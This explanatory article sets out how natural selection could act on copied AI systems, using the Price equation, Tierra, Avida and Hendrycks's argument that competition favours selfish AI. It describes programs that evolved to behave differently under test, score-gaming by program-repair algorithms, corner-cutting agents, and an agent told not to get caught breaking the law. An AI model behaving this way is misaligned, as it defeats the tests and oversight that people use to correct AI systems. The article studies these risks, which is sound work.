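# Natural selection acting on AI systems that copy themselves or are copied

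## How natural selection can act on software

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more copies than others and the copies resemble their originals. Darwin described it in plants and animals, but the process does not require flesh or genes, and researchers have run it on computers for decades. It now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because people copy AI systems in large numbers, alter the copies, keep the ones that do well and drop the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Hendrycks argued that competition will favour systems that spread at people's expense. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry most about AI that evolves outside human control. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that people are domesticating AI rather than letting it evolve uncontrolled.

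A small experiment shows how natural selection can ruin a program. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) that reproduce. Each model writes code that trains a new model to write the same code again. Training takes most of the computation. In one run, Hintze picked the parents of each generation from 100 models in proportion to how efficiently, and so how fast, each replicated. In generation 17, a mutant with wrecked settings barely trained its model. Nobody had designed it to skip this work, but doing so made it the fastest, and it was picked as parent 99 times out of 100. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

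### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). A population evolves while all three hold. Lewontin's wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which is stricter than necessary. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that if tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting fitness.

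Lewontin deliberately left a lot out of the list. It specifies no mechanism of inheritance. It does not require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat will still change in proportion if one divides faster. It does not require life either. Lewontin recounts test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied bare RNA molecules with occasional mistakes. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The chemical is a selection pressure, meaning any feature of the environment that makes some variants leave more copies than others.

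Several parts of an AI system can meet the conditions for natural selection. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file that can be copied exactly, and they vary when somebody trains a copy further. Code also copies exactly until a programmer or another program edits it. A system prompt, the standing text that tells a language model how to behave in a given use, is easy to copy, and anyone can reword it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built populations of twenty AI agents (language models connected to tools so that they can take actions) on one unchanging model, so agents differed only in their system prompts and new agents inherited nothing else. Memory files could be inherited in the same way. If an agent keeps notes for later sessions, a new agent started from a copy of those notes picks up the first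 agent's habits.

All of these are replicators in the broad sense, because their information ends up in later versions whether they copy themselves or people copy them. Differences in fitness are also common. For example, a firm starts more instances of the agent that earns more, and users download one model more often than another.

Fitness means how many working copies or successors a variant leaves compared with its rivals, not its quality or strength. The copies have to work because a variant can reproduce widely and still die out. Hintze's mutant won nearly every place as parent but had no line of descent a generation later. The speed of copying matters too. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members all split in two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but after ten days one founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants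 and one founder of the slow type has 32.

### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published a formula in 1970 that covers every case of this kind:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w

Here z is any measurable trait, and w is fitness, the number of copies a member leaves. Δz is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its copies. Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over the population.

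*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) gives the full derivation, which takes a few lines. If a type makes up a share q of the population, its descendants make up a share q′ = q × w / mean w of the next generation. The old mean of the trait is the sum of q × z over all types, and the new mean is the sum of q′ × (z + Δz). The change in the mean is therefore the sum of (q′ − q) × z, which equals Cov(w, z) / mean w, plus the sum of q′ × Δz, which equals E(w × Δz) / mean w.

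So the covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term covers any change in the trait between original and copy, such as from copying errors, a developer's edits or retraining. Frank stresses that this second term includes everything besides selection.

A hypothetical population of AI agents is half honest and half corner-cutting. An honest agent leaves 1.0 copies on average and a corner-cutter 1.1, perhaps because skipping the checks makes it cheaper to run. Corner-cutters have z = 1 and honest agents have z = 0, so the mean of z is the share of corner-cutters. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses the same device. Mean fitness is 1.05. The covariance of w and z is the mean of w × z, which is 0.55, minus the product of the two means, which is 0.525. Dividing the result, 0.025, by mean fitness gives 0.024. If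 the copies are exact, the other term is zero, so the share of corner-cutters rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation.

This small effect compounds. The ratio of corner-cutters to honest agents grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation, so after ten generations it is about 2.6 to 1, and corner-cutters make up about 72% of the population. After fifty generations it is roughly 117 to 1, or about 99%. If only one agent in a thousand cut corners at the start, its descendants would make up half the population after about 73 generations, unless chance wiped them out early on.

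The length of a generation depends on the replicator. Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years. Hendrycks argues that AI generations could pass within minutes, since changing a program is as easy as editing a file. That may be true of a reworded prompt, but it isn't true of a large model that somebody has to train from scratch each time.

The figures also assume that the 10% advantage lasts. Frank quotes critics, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, who call the equation a tautology. He agrees that it is a mathematical identity but defends it as a way to separate selection from everything else. Both points seem right, and the critics' point matters for AI because the 1.1 in the example is an assumption. The equation can't show whether corner-cutting agents leave more copies, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether they do.

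The second term deserves more attention than it usually gets because it includes corrections made by people. Suppose that in every generation inspectors catch one in twenty of the corner-cutters' copies and restore the honest settings. In the first generation, selection still adds 2.4 percentage points to the corner-cutters' share, but the repairs remove 2.6, so the share falls from 50% to 49.8%. If the inspections continue at this rate, the share settles at 45%. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) deals with cases like this, in which selection and transmission push a trait in opposite directions. If the inspectors catch more than one in eleven, corner-cutting dies out, even though corner-cutters still leave more copies.

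Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith describes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals vary in a strongly heritable trait that goes with higher fitness. The population stays exactly the same because offspring tend to have slightly less of the trait than their parents. A bias in copying can also produce change that looks like selection. To guard against this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a control population in which they removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy at arithmetic still rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the language model that reworded the prompts may have tended to make them more thorough.

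### Correlated traits

The covariance term measures association, whatever its cause. A trait that doesn't affect the number of copies can therefore spread or vanish if it shares a cause with one that does. Biologists call these correlated traits.

For example, one market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated paid agents for any answer and charged them for each token, the small unit of text that language models produce. Over 25 rounds, average use fell from 309 tokens per task to 160. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, though the market neither rewarded nor punished correct answers. Models multiply five-digit numbers more accurately when they write out the steps, which takes tokens. The experimenters chose arithmetic because they already knew of this link. In most uses of AI, nobody has a list of which traits are linked.

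A trait can also decay because selection does not maintain it. Hintze bred one line of models purely for skill at a block-catching game, and after 107 steps it played perfectly. At step 2, however, a mutation had made training continue needlessly in two of three models, which doubled the computation needed for a copy. The line kept the mutation because the amount of computation did not affect selection.

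### Selection by a chosen score and selection by survival

A genetic algorithm is a program that generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each with a formula chosen by the researcher (the fitness function), copies the best with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a breeder pairing the fastest horses, and contrasts it with set-ups that have no score or target. In those, programs compete for processor time or for storage space in which to write their copies, and the programs found later are those whose ancestors kept copying. The self-copying programs of Tierra, an early artificial world, evolved in this way. In the debate about AI, the breeder scenario is one in which humans set the criteria and control the copying. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread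 in an open environment and no human decides which of them do.

Programs selected by a score can score well without doing what the experimenter wanted. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of this, several of them from program repair. In one, a genetic algorithm called GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as being in order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores. When Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for average speed over the ground, he hoped they would evolve legs or slither, but he first got tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

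Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology, and the Price equation is the same for both. In practice, they differ in how people can correct unwanted results. Sims changed the trial so that a creature's initial fall no longer counted. The users of GenProg rewrote their scores or banned certain tricks, and eventually got working programs. Such fixes require someone who notices the problem and controls the copying. When there is no score to correct, people can only change the environment.

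Hintze's extinct population had died out because of a badly chosen score. In a further experiment, he dropped the score and gave every model the same computing budget, which had to cover the model's own training and each of its offspring. Nothing else determined which models reproduced. This time, a model that did not train properly gained no lasting advantage, because its offspring failed to develop. Within 16 generations, the share of exact copies among offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%.

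### Selfishness as behaviour

Hendrycks uses the word "selfishness" to sum up the traits of the AI agents that would be best at propagating themselves. In this debate, an AI system is selfish if it behaves in ways that increase its own spread at others' expense. The definition doesn't depend on what the system wants, or whether it wants anything, though the word may suggest a character and a motive to newcomers. Applying it means counting copies and seeing who is worse off. The corner-cutting agent is selfish if it gains its extra 10% by skipping checks that its users pay for, but an agent that does all the work and gains the same 10% through a better algorithm is not.

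Selection can favor harmful behavior even when the agents don't intend it. The agents in the simulated market never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have schemed. The prompts that led to short, wrong answers still took over, and those answers would have harmed anyone who relied on them.

Hendrycks expects much more than this from successful agents, including deception, manipulation of their overseers and a drive for power. Those behaviours require abilities that an arithmetic prompt lacks. The definition covers them, but that is no reason to think selection leads to them from wrong answers that take little work to produce.

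### Too little error and too much

Selection uses up the variation it acts on. Frank shows that the covariance term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, so there is no selection without variance. In the example of the honest and corner-cutting agents, the share rises by 2.4 percentage points in the first generation and by less than a tenth of a point around the fiftieth. If every copy is exact, the process ends once a single type remains. This is why Hintze says that a language model that reproduces by copying its own weight file replicates but does not evolve. Selection would still change the mix in a population of different models of this kind, until one type was left or somebody released a new one.

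Selection can also make copying exact. In a separate set of runs, Hintze let models copy and mutate their own weights directly. In twelve populations, the same change appeared, a stray symbol that turned the mutating part of the code into a comment, which computers ignore. Models with this change passed on their weights unaltered. Since most mutations broke the copying code, a model that had stopped mutating lost no offspring to them, and its descendants took over. When Hintze gave every exact copy zero fitness, all 80 populations under that rule died out.

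Too much error is fatal in another way. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971, and biologists call it the error threshold. Suppose that the best version of a program is L characters long, that each character has the probability u of coming out wrong, and that this version leaves s times as many copies as the defective versions around it. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u) to the power L. The best version persists only if

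s × (1 − u)^L > 1

which means, roughly, that u must stay below ln(s) / L.

A program that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals can still die out if too many of those copies contain errors. If the program is 1,000 characters long and copying makes one error per 2,000 characters, about 61% of its copies are perfect. It then leaves 1.21 perfect copies for every copy a rival leaves, so the error-free version survives and settles at about a fifth of the population. At one error per 1,000 characters, only 37% of its copies are perfect, the ratio falls to 0.74, and the error-free version disappears even though it still leaves more copies than any other. The highest error rate it can survive is about one in 1,440 characters. A program twice as long would need about half that error rate, and a 1,000-character program with an advantage of only 10%, like that of the corner-cutters, would need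 a rate below about one in 10,500.

Eigen's model assumes that defective versions can still reproduce. If most of them cannot, a population that makes too many copying errors may die out. Hintze saw this in the models that mutated their own weights. Most populations died out at the highest of four mutation rates, where about one weight in 10,000 changed per copy, or roughly one change each time a model of 10,761 weights was copied.

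However, counting wrong characters can mislead when the replicator is a text that a language model reads, because the behaviour a prompt produces can outlast its wording. Heredity, as Godfrey-Smith puts it, only requires that parent and offspring resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations. In the simulated market, the model that ran the agents also reworded the whole system prompt at every reproduction. By Eigen's arithmetic on characters, nothing should have survived that. In eight of the ten market runs that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

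## What self-copying programs have evolved to do in experiments

In 1953, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli began running evolution experiments on one of the first electronic computers, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He filled a row of 512 memory cells with whole numbers and repeatedly applied a fixed rule that copied each number into other cells, at distances that depended on its own value and on the numbers it met. Some groups of numbers could reproduce only together. Barricelli called these groups numerical organisms and reported that some were parasites of others.

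Barricelli's numbers depended on his rule to copy them. In most later experiments, the programs contain the code that copies them, so selection can also change how they copy themselves.

### Tierra

Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted a second example of life to compare with life on Earth. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he started his system, Tierra, from a single program he had written by hand and set no target for it to reach. His *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra at length.

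Tierra is a simulated computer whose programs share a memory of about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running briefly. When programs fill 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them. It generally deletes the oldest first, but it deletes programs that make many errors sooner. The system also flips bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which causes most of the variation. A line of programs survives only if it gets enough memory and processor time to replace the members it loses.

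Ray gave the programs only partial protection from one another. A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a block reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere. To jump to a piece of code, such as its copying routine, a program gives a short pattern, and the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest match, which may lie inside another program.

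The ancestor was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. It located its own beginning and end, subtracted to get its length, and reserved a block of memory that long. Then it copied its instructions into the block one at a time and split the copy off as a new program with its own processor. The first copy took 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 of these programs had filled the memory and the reaper began killing programs.

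Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps. A single flipped bit in instruction 42 could produce one, because it turned the pattern that marked the copying routine into the pattern that marked the program's end. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45 into its offspring, leaving out the copying routine. When the offspring searched for the routine, the system found the nearest match in a neighbour, and the offspring's processor ran the neighbour's code. This took no processor time from the neighbour, and Ray says that such parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them. Their shorter length helped them compete. The ancestor's routine took ten steps to copy each instruction, so leaving out 35 saved roughly 350 steps per copy.

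A parasite needed a host nearby, since its search usually reached only 200 to 400 instructions. When parasites became common and hosts scarce, most searches failed. The failures counted as errors, and the reaper deleted the parasites. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in turn, as predators and prey do in ecologists' models.

Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it multiplied a little and then died out, whereas it could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. Resistant programs dominated some populations for long periods, but occasionally a 51-instruction parasite invaded. The one Ray tested was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions in place of one. He also tested fourteen other 51-instruction parasites, and none could invade.

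Parasites of parasites also evolved, and Ray called them hyper-parasites. One had 80 instructions, like the ancestor, but 19 of them were different. When a parasite's processor ran this program's copying routine, the routine never returned control to the parasite. Instead, it loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite.

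The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then spread. They could copy themselves only when a similar program lay next to them in memory, because they relied on the neighbour to pass control along. Ray thinks selection favoured this arrangement because it allowed shorter programs. Eventually, cheats of 27 instructions settled between the cooperating neighbours and captured control as it passed. The sequence from the first parasites to the cheats took about a billion steps.

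Lehman and colleagues report that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that innovation was the surprising thing.

The programs also became more efficient. The shortest self-copier had 22 instructions and took 146 steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor. At the end of a run of 15 billion steps, Ray examined a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, a technique human programmers also use. It had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time.

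Much of this depended on how Ray divided processor time among programs. When every program gets an equal turn, short programs copy themselves faster, and Ray studied parasites in detail only under settings that favoured short programs. When he gave longer programs proportionately longer turns, programs with eighty-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within one or two million steps. In one run that favoured length, programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions. The prompts in the simulated market responded in the same way to a charge for tokens. Tierra is therefore good evidence that parasites can evolve where they gain by leaving work to others, but much weaker evidence that they evolve everywhere.

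### Avida and the programs that stopped copying under test

Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written self-copier, usually about 50 instructions long. Its programs get extra processor time for performing computing tasks that the experimenters choose. The experimenters therefore reward particular behaviors, as a breeder would, while the programs do their own copying.

Rewarding programs for completing tasks can lead them to evolve complicated abilities. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Lenski's team in which the hardest task was to determine whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved a solution. The solutions all differed, and they used between 17 and 43 instructions. Some of the mutations that led to them were harmful, and two of these halved the program's fitness before a later mutation completed the solution.

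In another experiment, Charles Ofria was studying how organisms, as Avida's users call the programs, cope with high mutation rates. To isolate the effect of those rates, he wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, but then began to rise again.

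Ofria found that he had used the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they seemed harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly in the main population.

This behavior could evolve without any organism knowing it was being tested. Suppose that a thousand different mutants all copy 10% faster than their parents, and that one happens to contain a comparison that makes it halt on the test's inputs. The test deletes the other 999, leaving a survivor that copies 10% faster than everything that remains. Its descendants then take over, as the corner-cutting agents did. The test also helps the survivor by removing the fast mutants that would have competed with it. Selection favors halting on those inputs because the test created a correlation between halting on them and leaving more copies.

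Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same range that organisms received in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still crept up. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms now performed them only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow enough to pass the test. Because the system tested only new mutants, an organism that passed once was not tested again, and neither were its exact copies.

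Ofria finally solved the problem by giving up the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleted any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. Because organisms were now measured in the environment where they normally lived, selection could no longer favor those that behaved differently when tested.

The story is a first-hand account without counts or repeated runs. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. But the mechanism is simple enough to believe, and a recent experiment with replicators that arose from random code produced a milder version of it.

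### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-copying could arise without such a program. Their main experiment used 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters, in a very simple language they named BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and cut it in half, so a program could overwrite itself and its partner. The system did not score programs and had no built-in way to reproduce them.

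Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, but within 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 shorter runs. When the researchers added one hand-written self-copier to the random programs, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Half the time, it was the second program in a pair, where its partner's code could destroy it before it ran.

Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, in which a single character can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. They also arose in the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. The researchers never saw any arise in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, though a replicator they wrote by hand spread quickly. The shortest they could write took 60 characters, or 25 in a modified version of the language, far more than the first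 replicators in the other languages. They suspect that the length of the shortest possible replicator largely determines whether self-copying can start by chance.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, not through random mutation. A Google team that includes Agüera y Arcas has since revised this conclusion. In *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), the team developed a way to detect a replicator as soon as it appears, before it takes over. The interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million tests of individual programs, compared with 29 million for strings of purely random characters. But when the team made instructions more common among the random characters, and counted one other useful character as an instruction, 94,000 strings were enough.

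Self-copying programs need other programs to spread, because a copier that never interacts with one has nowhere to put its copies. When Knierim and colleagues limited how programs could combine copied pieces of code, replicators still appeared but did not take over. In AI, copying does not have to arise by luck because people already write software that copies, so it matters more which other systems a copy can reach and displace.

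In BFF, a self-copying program can displace all the others. The number of programs is fixed, so every successful copy erases another program. These replicators are therefore selfish, in the behavioural sense, from their first copy.

### Copying and problem-solving together

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a useful task to this kind of system. They started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each and divided them among 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial for the programs to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs was certain to be selected for an interaction, while one that failed had a 30% chance. A program that solved the problem still had to copy itself by overwriting its partner in the interaction.

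Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve mathematics problems. But the first replicators to spread copied themselves with a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for a calculation. As they overwrote programs that could solve problems, the number of solved problems fell. The solvers were more than three times as likely to be selected, but this didn't help them spread because they couldn't copy themselves.

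A more compact replicator later took over. It used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes and could use the rest of its program to carry a solution. The number of solved problems then recovered and grew. This replicator also survived mutations better and took over even when problem-solving brought no reward, but the reward sped up the takeover. When the researchers removed the block-copying instruction and similar instructions from the language, a different compact replicator evolved. It completed its takeover within ten million rounds only when the programs had problems to solve.

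Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which programs lost some of their chance to interact for every step they used in the test. Programs evolved that saved steps by running different code in the test than in ordinary interactions. The researchers had penalized steps and got answers that took fewer of them, so nobody was deceived. Still, selection had again produced programs that behaved differently under test than elsewhere, this time in a separate system and with a different reward.

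### Programs that do not steal

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite of Tierra's parasites. They also used random 32-byte Z80 programs (16,384 of them), but made energy scarce. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and used one unit for every instruction it ran. When two programs met, both ran at once on their shared memory, and the one with more energy was more likely to run the next instruction.

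The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but wastes 20% of it. They set out the dilemma with a formula for the energy that each program gains or loses in a meeting. For a replicator that needs 11 instructions to copy itself, and a theft of 16 units, the formula gives these values:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | +13 | −3 |
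| **Program steals** | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gets more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In its standard form, with random partners and no memory of past meetings, cooperation usually collapses.

Here, however, Jha and colleagues found that stealing became rare, both at several fixed sizes of theft and when programs could set the size themselves. They attribute this to the energy lost when both programs steal. Both need that energy to run, so copying slows down and is more likely to fail. Programs that don't steal build up energy over several rounds and run faster in later meetings. In one recorded meeting, such a program overwrote a thief's code before the thief had finished running it.

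The researchers also checked whether constant mutation was breaking the code of programs that stole. They turned mutation off and put working replicators and the STEAL instruction into a random population, each at 1%. Programs that stole remained a minority, and they did significantly worse when each theft took 32 units instead of 16.

The table seems to predict the wrong winner because it shows payoffs in energy, while selection depends on how many copies a program leaves. A thief can leave a meeting with more energy and still lose its place in memory. The experiment's prisoner's dilemma is therefore about energy, and it isn't clear that programs ever faced one about copies.

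Jha and colleagues also use the word "cooperative" in a weak sense. They apply it to any program that does not take its partner's energy by running STEAL while copying itself. They acknowledge that these programs still reproduce by overwriting others, which may include their partners. Selection removed a wasteful form of theft, but the programs competed for memory as before.

In further experiments, programs had to solve mathematical problems to earn extra energy. They could take a safer route alone or a joint route with several steps. The joint route spread, and it is closer to what people usually mean by cooperation.

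### When exploitation paid

How programs exploited each other depended on what they could access. Tierra's programs could run each other's code but not overwrite it, so parasites used other programs' copying routines and hyper-parasites took over processors. BFF had no such protection, and its replicators overwrote their partners. Protecting code from being overwritten changed the harm programs did but didn't prevent it. Tierra's first parasites could coexist indefinitely with their hosts, while BFF's replicators erased the programs they exploited.

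The results also depended on whether taking a resource destroyed any of it. A Tierra parasite could use its host's copying routine repeatedly without wearing it out. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, a program that stole energy wasted a fifth of what it took, and the loss slowed its own copying. The researchers left out theft without waste because they expected it to turn the system into pure competition. Their result may not apply to resources that pass intact between owners, as money, data and computer time often do.

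Tierra's parasites declined whenever hosts became scarce, but they also helped preserve variety. When Ray ran a population with hosts of twenty different lengths for 30 million steps, only eight lengths survived. With a parasite added, sixteen lengths survived, including the parasite.

Living among relatives favoured cooperation. Tierra's cooperators evolved after the hyper-parasites had made the population more uniform. When energy was unevenly spread, the programs in the study by Jha and colleagues maintained their energy and complexity only when they interacted with immediate neighbours alone, which were often close copies. With random partners, populations collapsed into simpler programs with less energy. But cheats can exploit neighbours that reliably help each other, as 27-instruction programs did in Tierra.

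### From tiny programs to AI systems

These programs are very small, and several of the systems were built to make evolution easy. Ray gave Tierra just 32 instructions because he expected almost any random change to ordinary machine code to break it. For the same reason, he thought computer viruses and worms, which already copied themselves, were unlikely to evolve. Hintze had the same problem when his language models reproduced by writing out program code, since every mutation in his smallest ancestor was fatal. System prompts are much less fragile because they can still work after rewording.

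The pace of evolution in these experiments doesn't carry over to AI either. The ancestor in Tierra needed only 839 steps to make a copy, and a run could last billions of steps, whereas training a new large model for each generation is expensive. The number of steps before parasites appeared in Tierra therefore can't be converted into months or years for AI.

Tierra's programs differ most from AI systems in that nobody used them for anything. They lasted only by copying themselves, whereas people usually copy an AI system because they want what it does. Avida and the work by Cicala and colleagues are better guides to AI systems, because doing useful tasks improved a program's chances of survival. In both, programs evolved to be good at their tasks. But rewarding useful tasks did not keep out programs that did none, if those programs were better at copying themselves.

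The programs also ran in isolation. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety, since its programs were then only data to the real machine and could not spread as a virus would. Tierra's rules stayed the same during a run, and the programs could not change them in response to a parasite. AI developers can change the rules, but so could Ofria, and he needed several attempts even though he controlled the whole system and could inspect every program in it.

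These experiments show that parasites, cheats and programs that behave differently when tested can evolve without intelligence or intent. Whether selection pushes AI systems the same way depends on conditions that differ between kinds of AI.

The Avida case probably applies best to AI systems, because it depends little on the details of the programs. It requires a test that removes some variants, a detectable difference between the test and normal use, and inherited variation in how systems respond to that difference. AI developers already test their models and drop those that fail, and test questions often differ from what users ask. It is less certain that developers test enough variants, over enough generations, for selection to have much effect.

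## The view that competition between firms and armed forces selects for selfish AI

Parasites evolved in Tierra because programs that left work to others could copy themselves faster. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will likewise favour AI agents that spread at people's expense. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to them.

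He thinks some developers may build agents that treat people well, but he expects others to build less scrupulous agents that win more business and leave more copies. Making one company's AI safe would therefore not be enough.

Hendrycks states the conclusion more strongly in his lecture slides than in the paper. In the slides, he claims that natural selection "will dominate" and that advanced AIs will be selfish, while in the paper he writes only "may". He narrows the gap by arguing that some natural selection is certain once AI meets the basic conditions for it, so that only its intensity is in doubt. He expects selection to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, differ widely and face hard competition.

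Intensity matters because people also remove bad variants. Suppose that selfish agents leave a fraction *a* more copies than honest ones, and that people catch and correct a fraction *d* of those copies. The ratio of selfish to honest agents then changes every generation by a factor of

(1 + a) × (1 − d)

With an advantage of 10% and a correction rate of 12%, the factor is 0.968, and the ratio falls by almost half in twenty generations. If companies halve their checks to save money, the correction rate drops to 6%, the factor rises to 1.034, and the ratio nearly doubles over the same period. In these terms, Hendrycks's argument is that competition both raises the advantage *a* and lowers the correction rate *d*, because it rewards agents that take every opportunity and penalises companies that spend time on checks.

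Hendrycks doesn't estimate the strength of either the competitive pressure or the corrections to it. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the lack of a model in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and that he wanted to see one before accepting such an extreme conclusion. The objection is fair, because the verbal argument identifies only the direction of the pressure, and the outcome depends on its strength relative to the corrections.

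### How AI meets the conditions for selection

Hendrycks imagines a company called OpenMind to show what would prevent natural selection. OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals. Its researchers are careful and incorruptible, and nearly every advanced AI has the character they intended. He thinks this highly improbable, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt their agents accordingly. Varied groups of models also tend to be more accurate than any one model.

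The claim that AI agents will vary is strong, since many companies already sell models and their customers modify them. But selection for selfishness requires agents to vary in selfishness, and they can differ in many ways without doing so. If most agents run on a handful of models, they may share most of their dispositions even when they do very different jobs.

Hendrycks argues that heredity only requires later versions to resemble earlier ones, and that nothing has to reproduce. A developer can copy a model, modify it, or train a new one from scratch with the same design, data and training tasks. A rival can also imitate the model. In his example, Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft built its replacement browser, Edge, on the technology underlying Chrome. As a result, a competitor's product now contains much of Chrome's design.

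The Price equation requires only resemblance, but the kind of resemblance affects which traits spread. Someone who copies a model's weights also copies traits that nobody has noticed, including harmful ones. A company that imitates a rival's product sees only what the product does, so it may reproduce the features customers like without the hidden faults.

Hendrycks states the conditions more precisely in his appendix, following Godfrey-Smith. One of them is that copies keep the variation "without developmental bias", meaning that nothing systematically shifts the trait from one version to the next. Developers who retrain each new model to be more honest introduce such a bias, and like the inspectors' repairs, it can outweigh selection.

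Differences in fitness are the easiest condition to meet, because people more often adopt agents that are accurate, cheap and efficient. This doesn't show that selection favours selfishness, so Hendrycks also argues from history that competition has already favoured less controllable AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero could learn chess and other games by playing against itself, but people could no longer inspect rules to see how it reasoned. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned.

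The history supports part of his case. Developers gave up transparency because less transparent methods performed better, which makes opacity a correlated trait. But the history doesn't show that the resulting systems became more deceptive or harder to switch off.

### Breaking the law and getting caught

Hendrycks's clearest example of selection for selfishness concerns the limits that companies place on their agents. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The competitor's agent has all the legal options and some illegal ones too. It may seldom use the illegal ones, but it does better whenever breaking the law would help and nobody is likely to notice.

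Suppose an illegal shortcut saves a company $100,000 and carries a fine of $1 million. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is $50,000, so the less constrained agent takes the shortcut and comes out $50,000 ahead on average. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is $200,000, so the agent obeys the law and does as well as its law-abiding rival. As long as the agent judges the odds correctly, its extra options never make it worse off.

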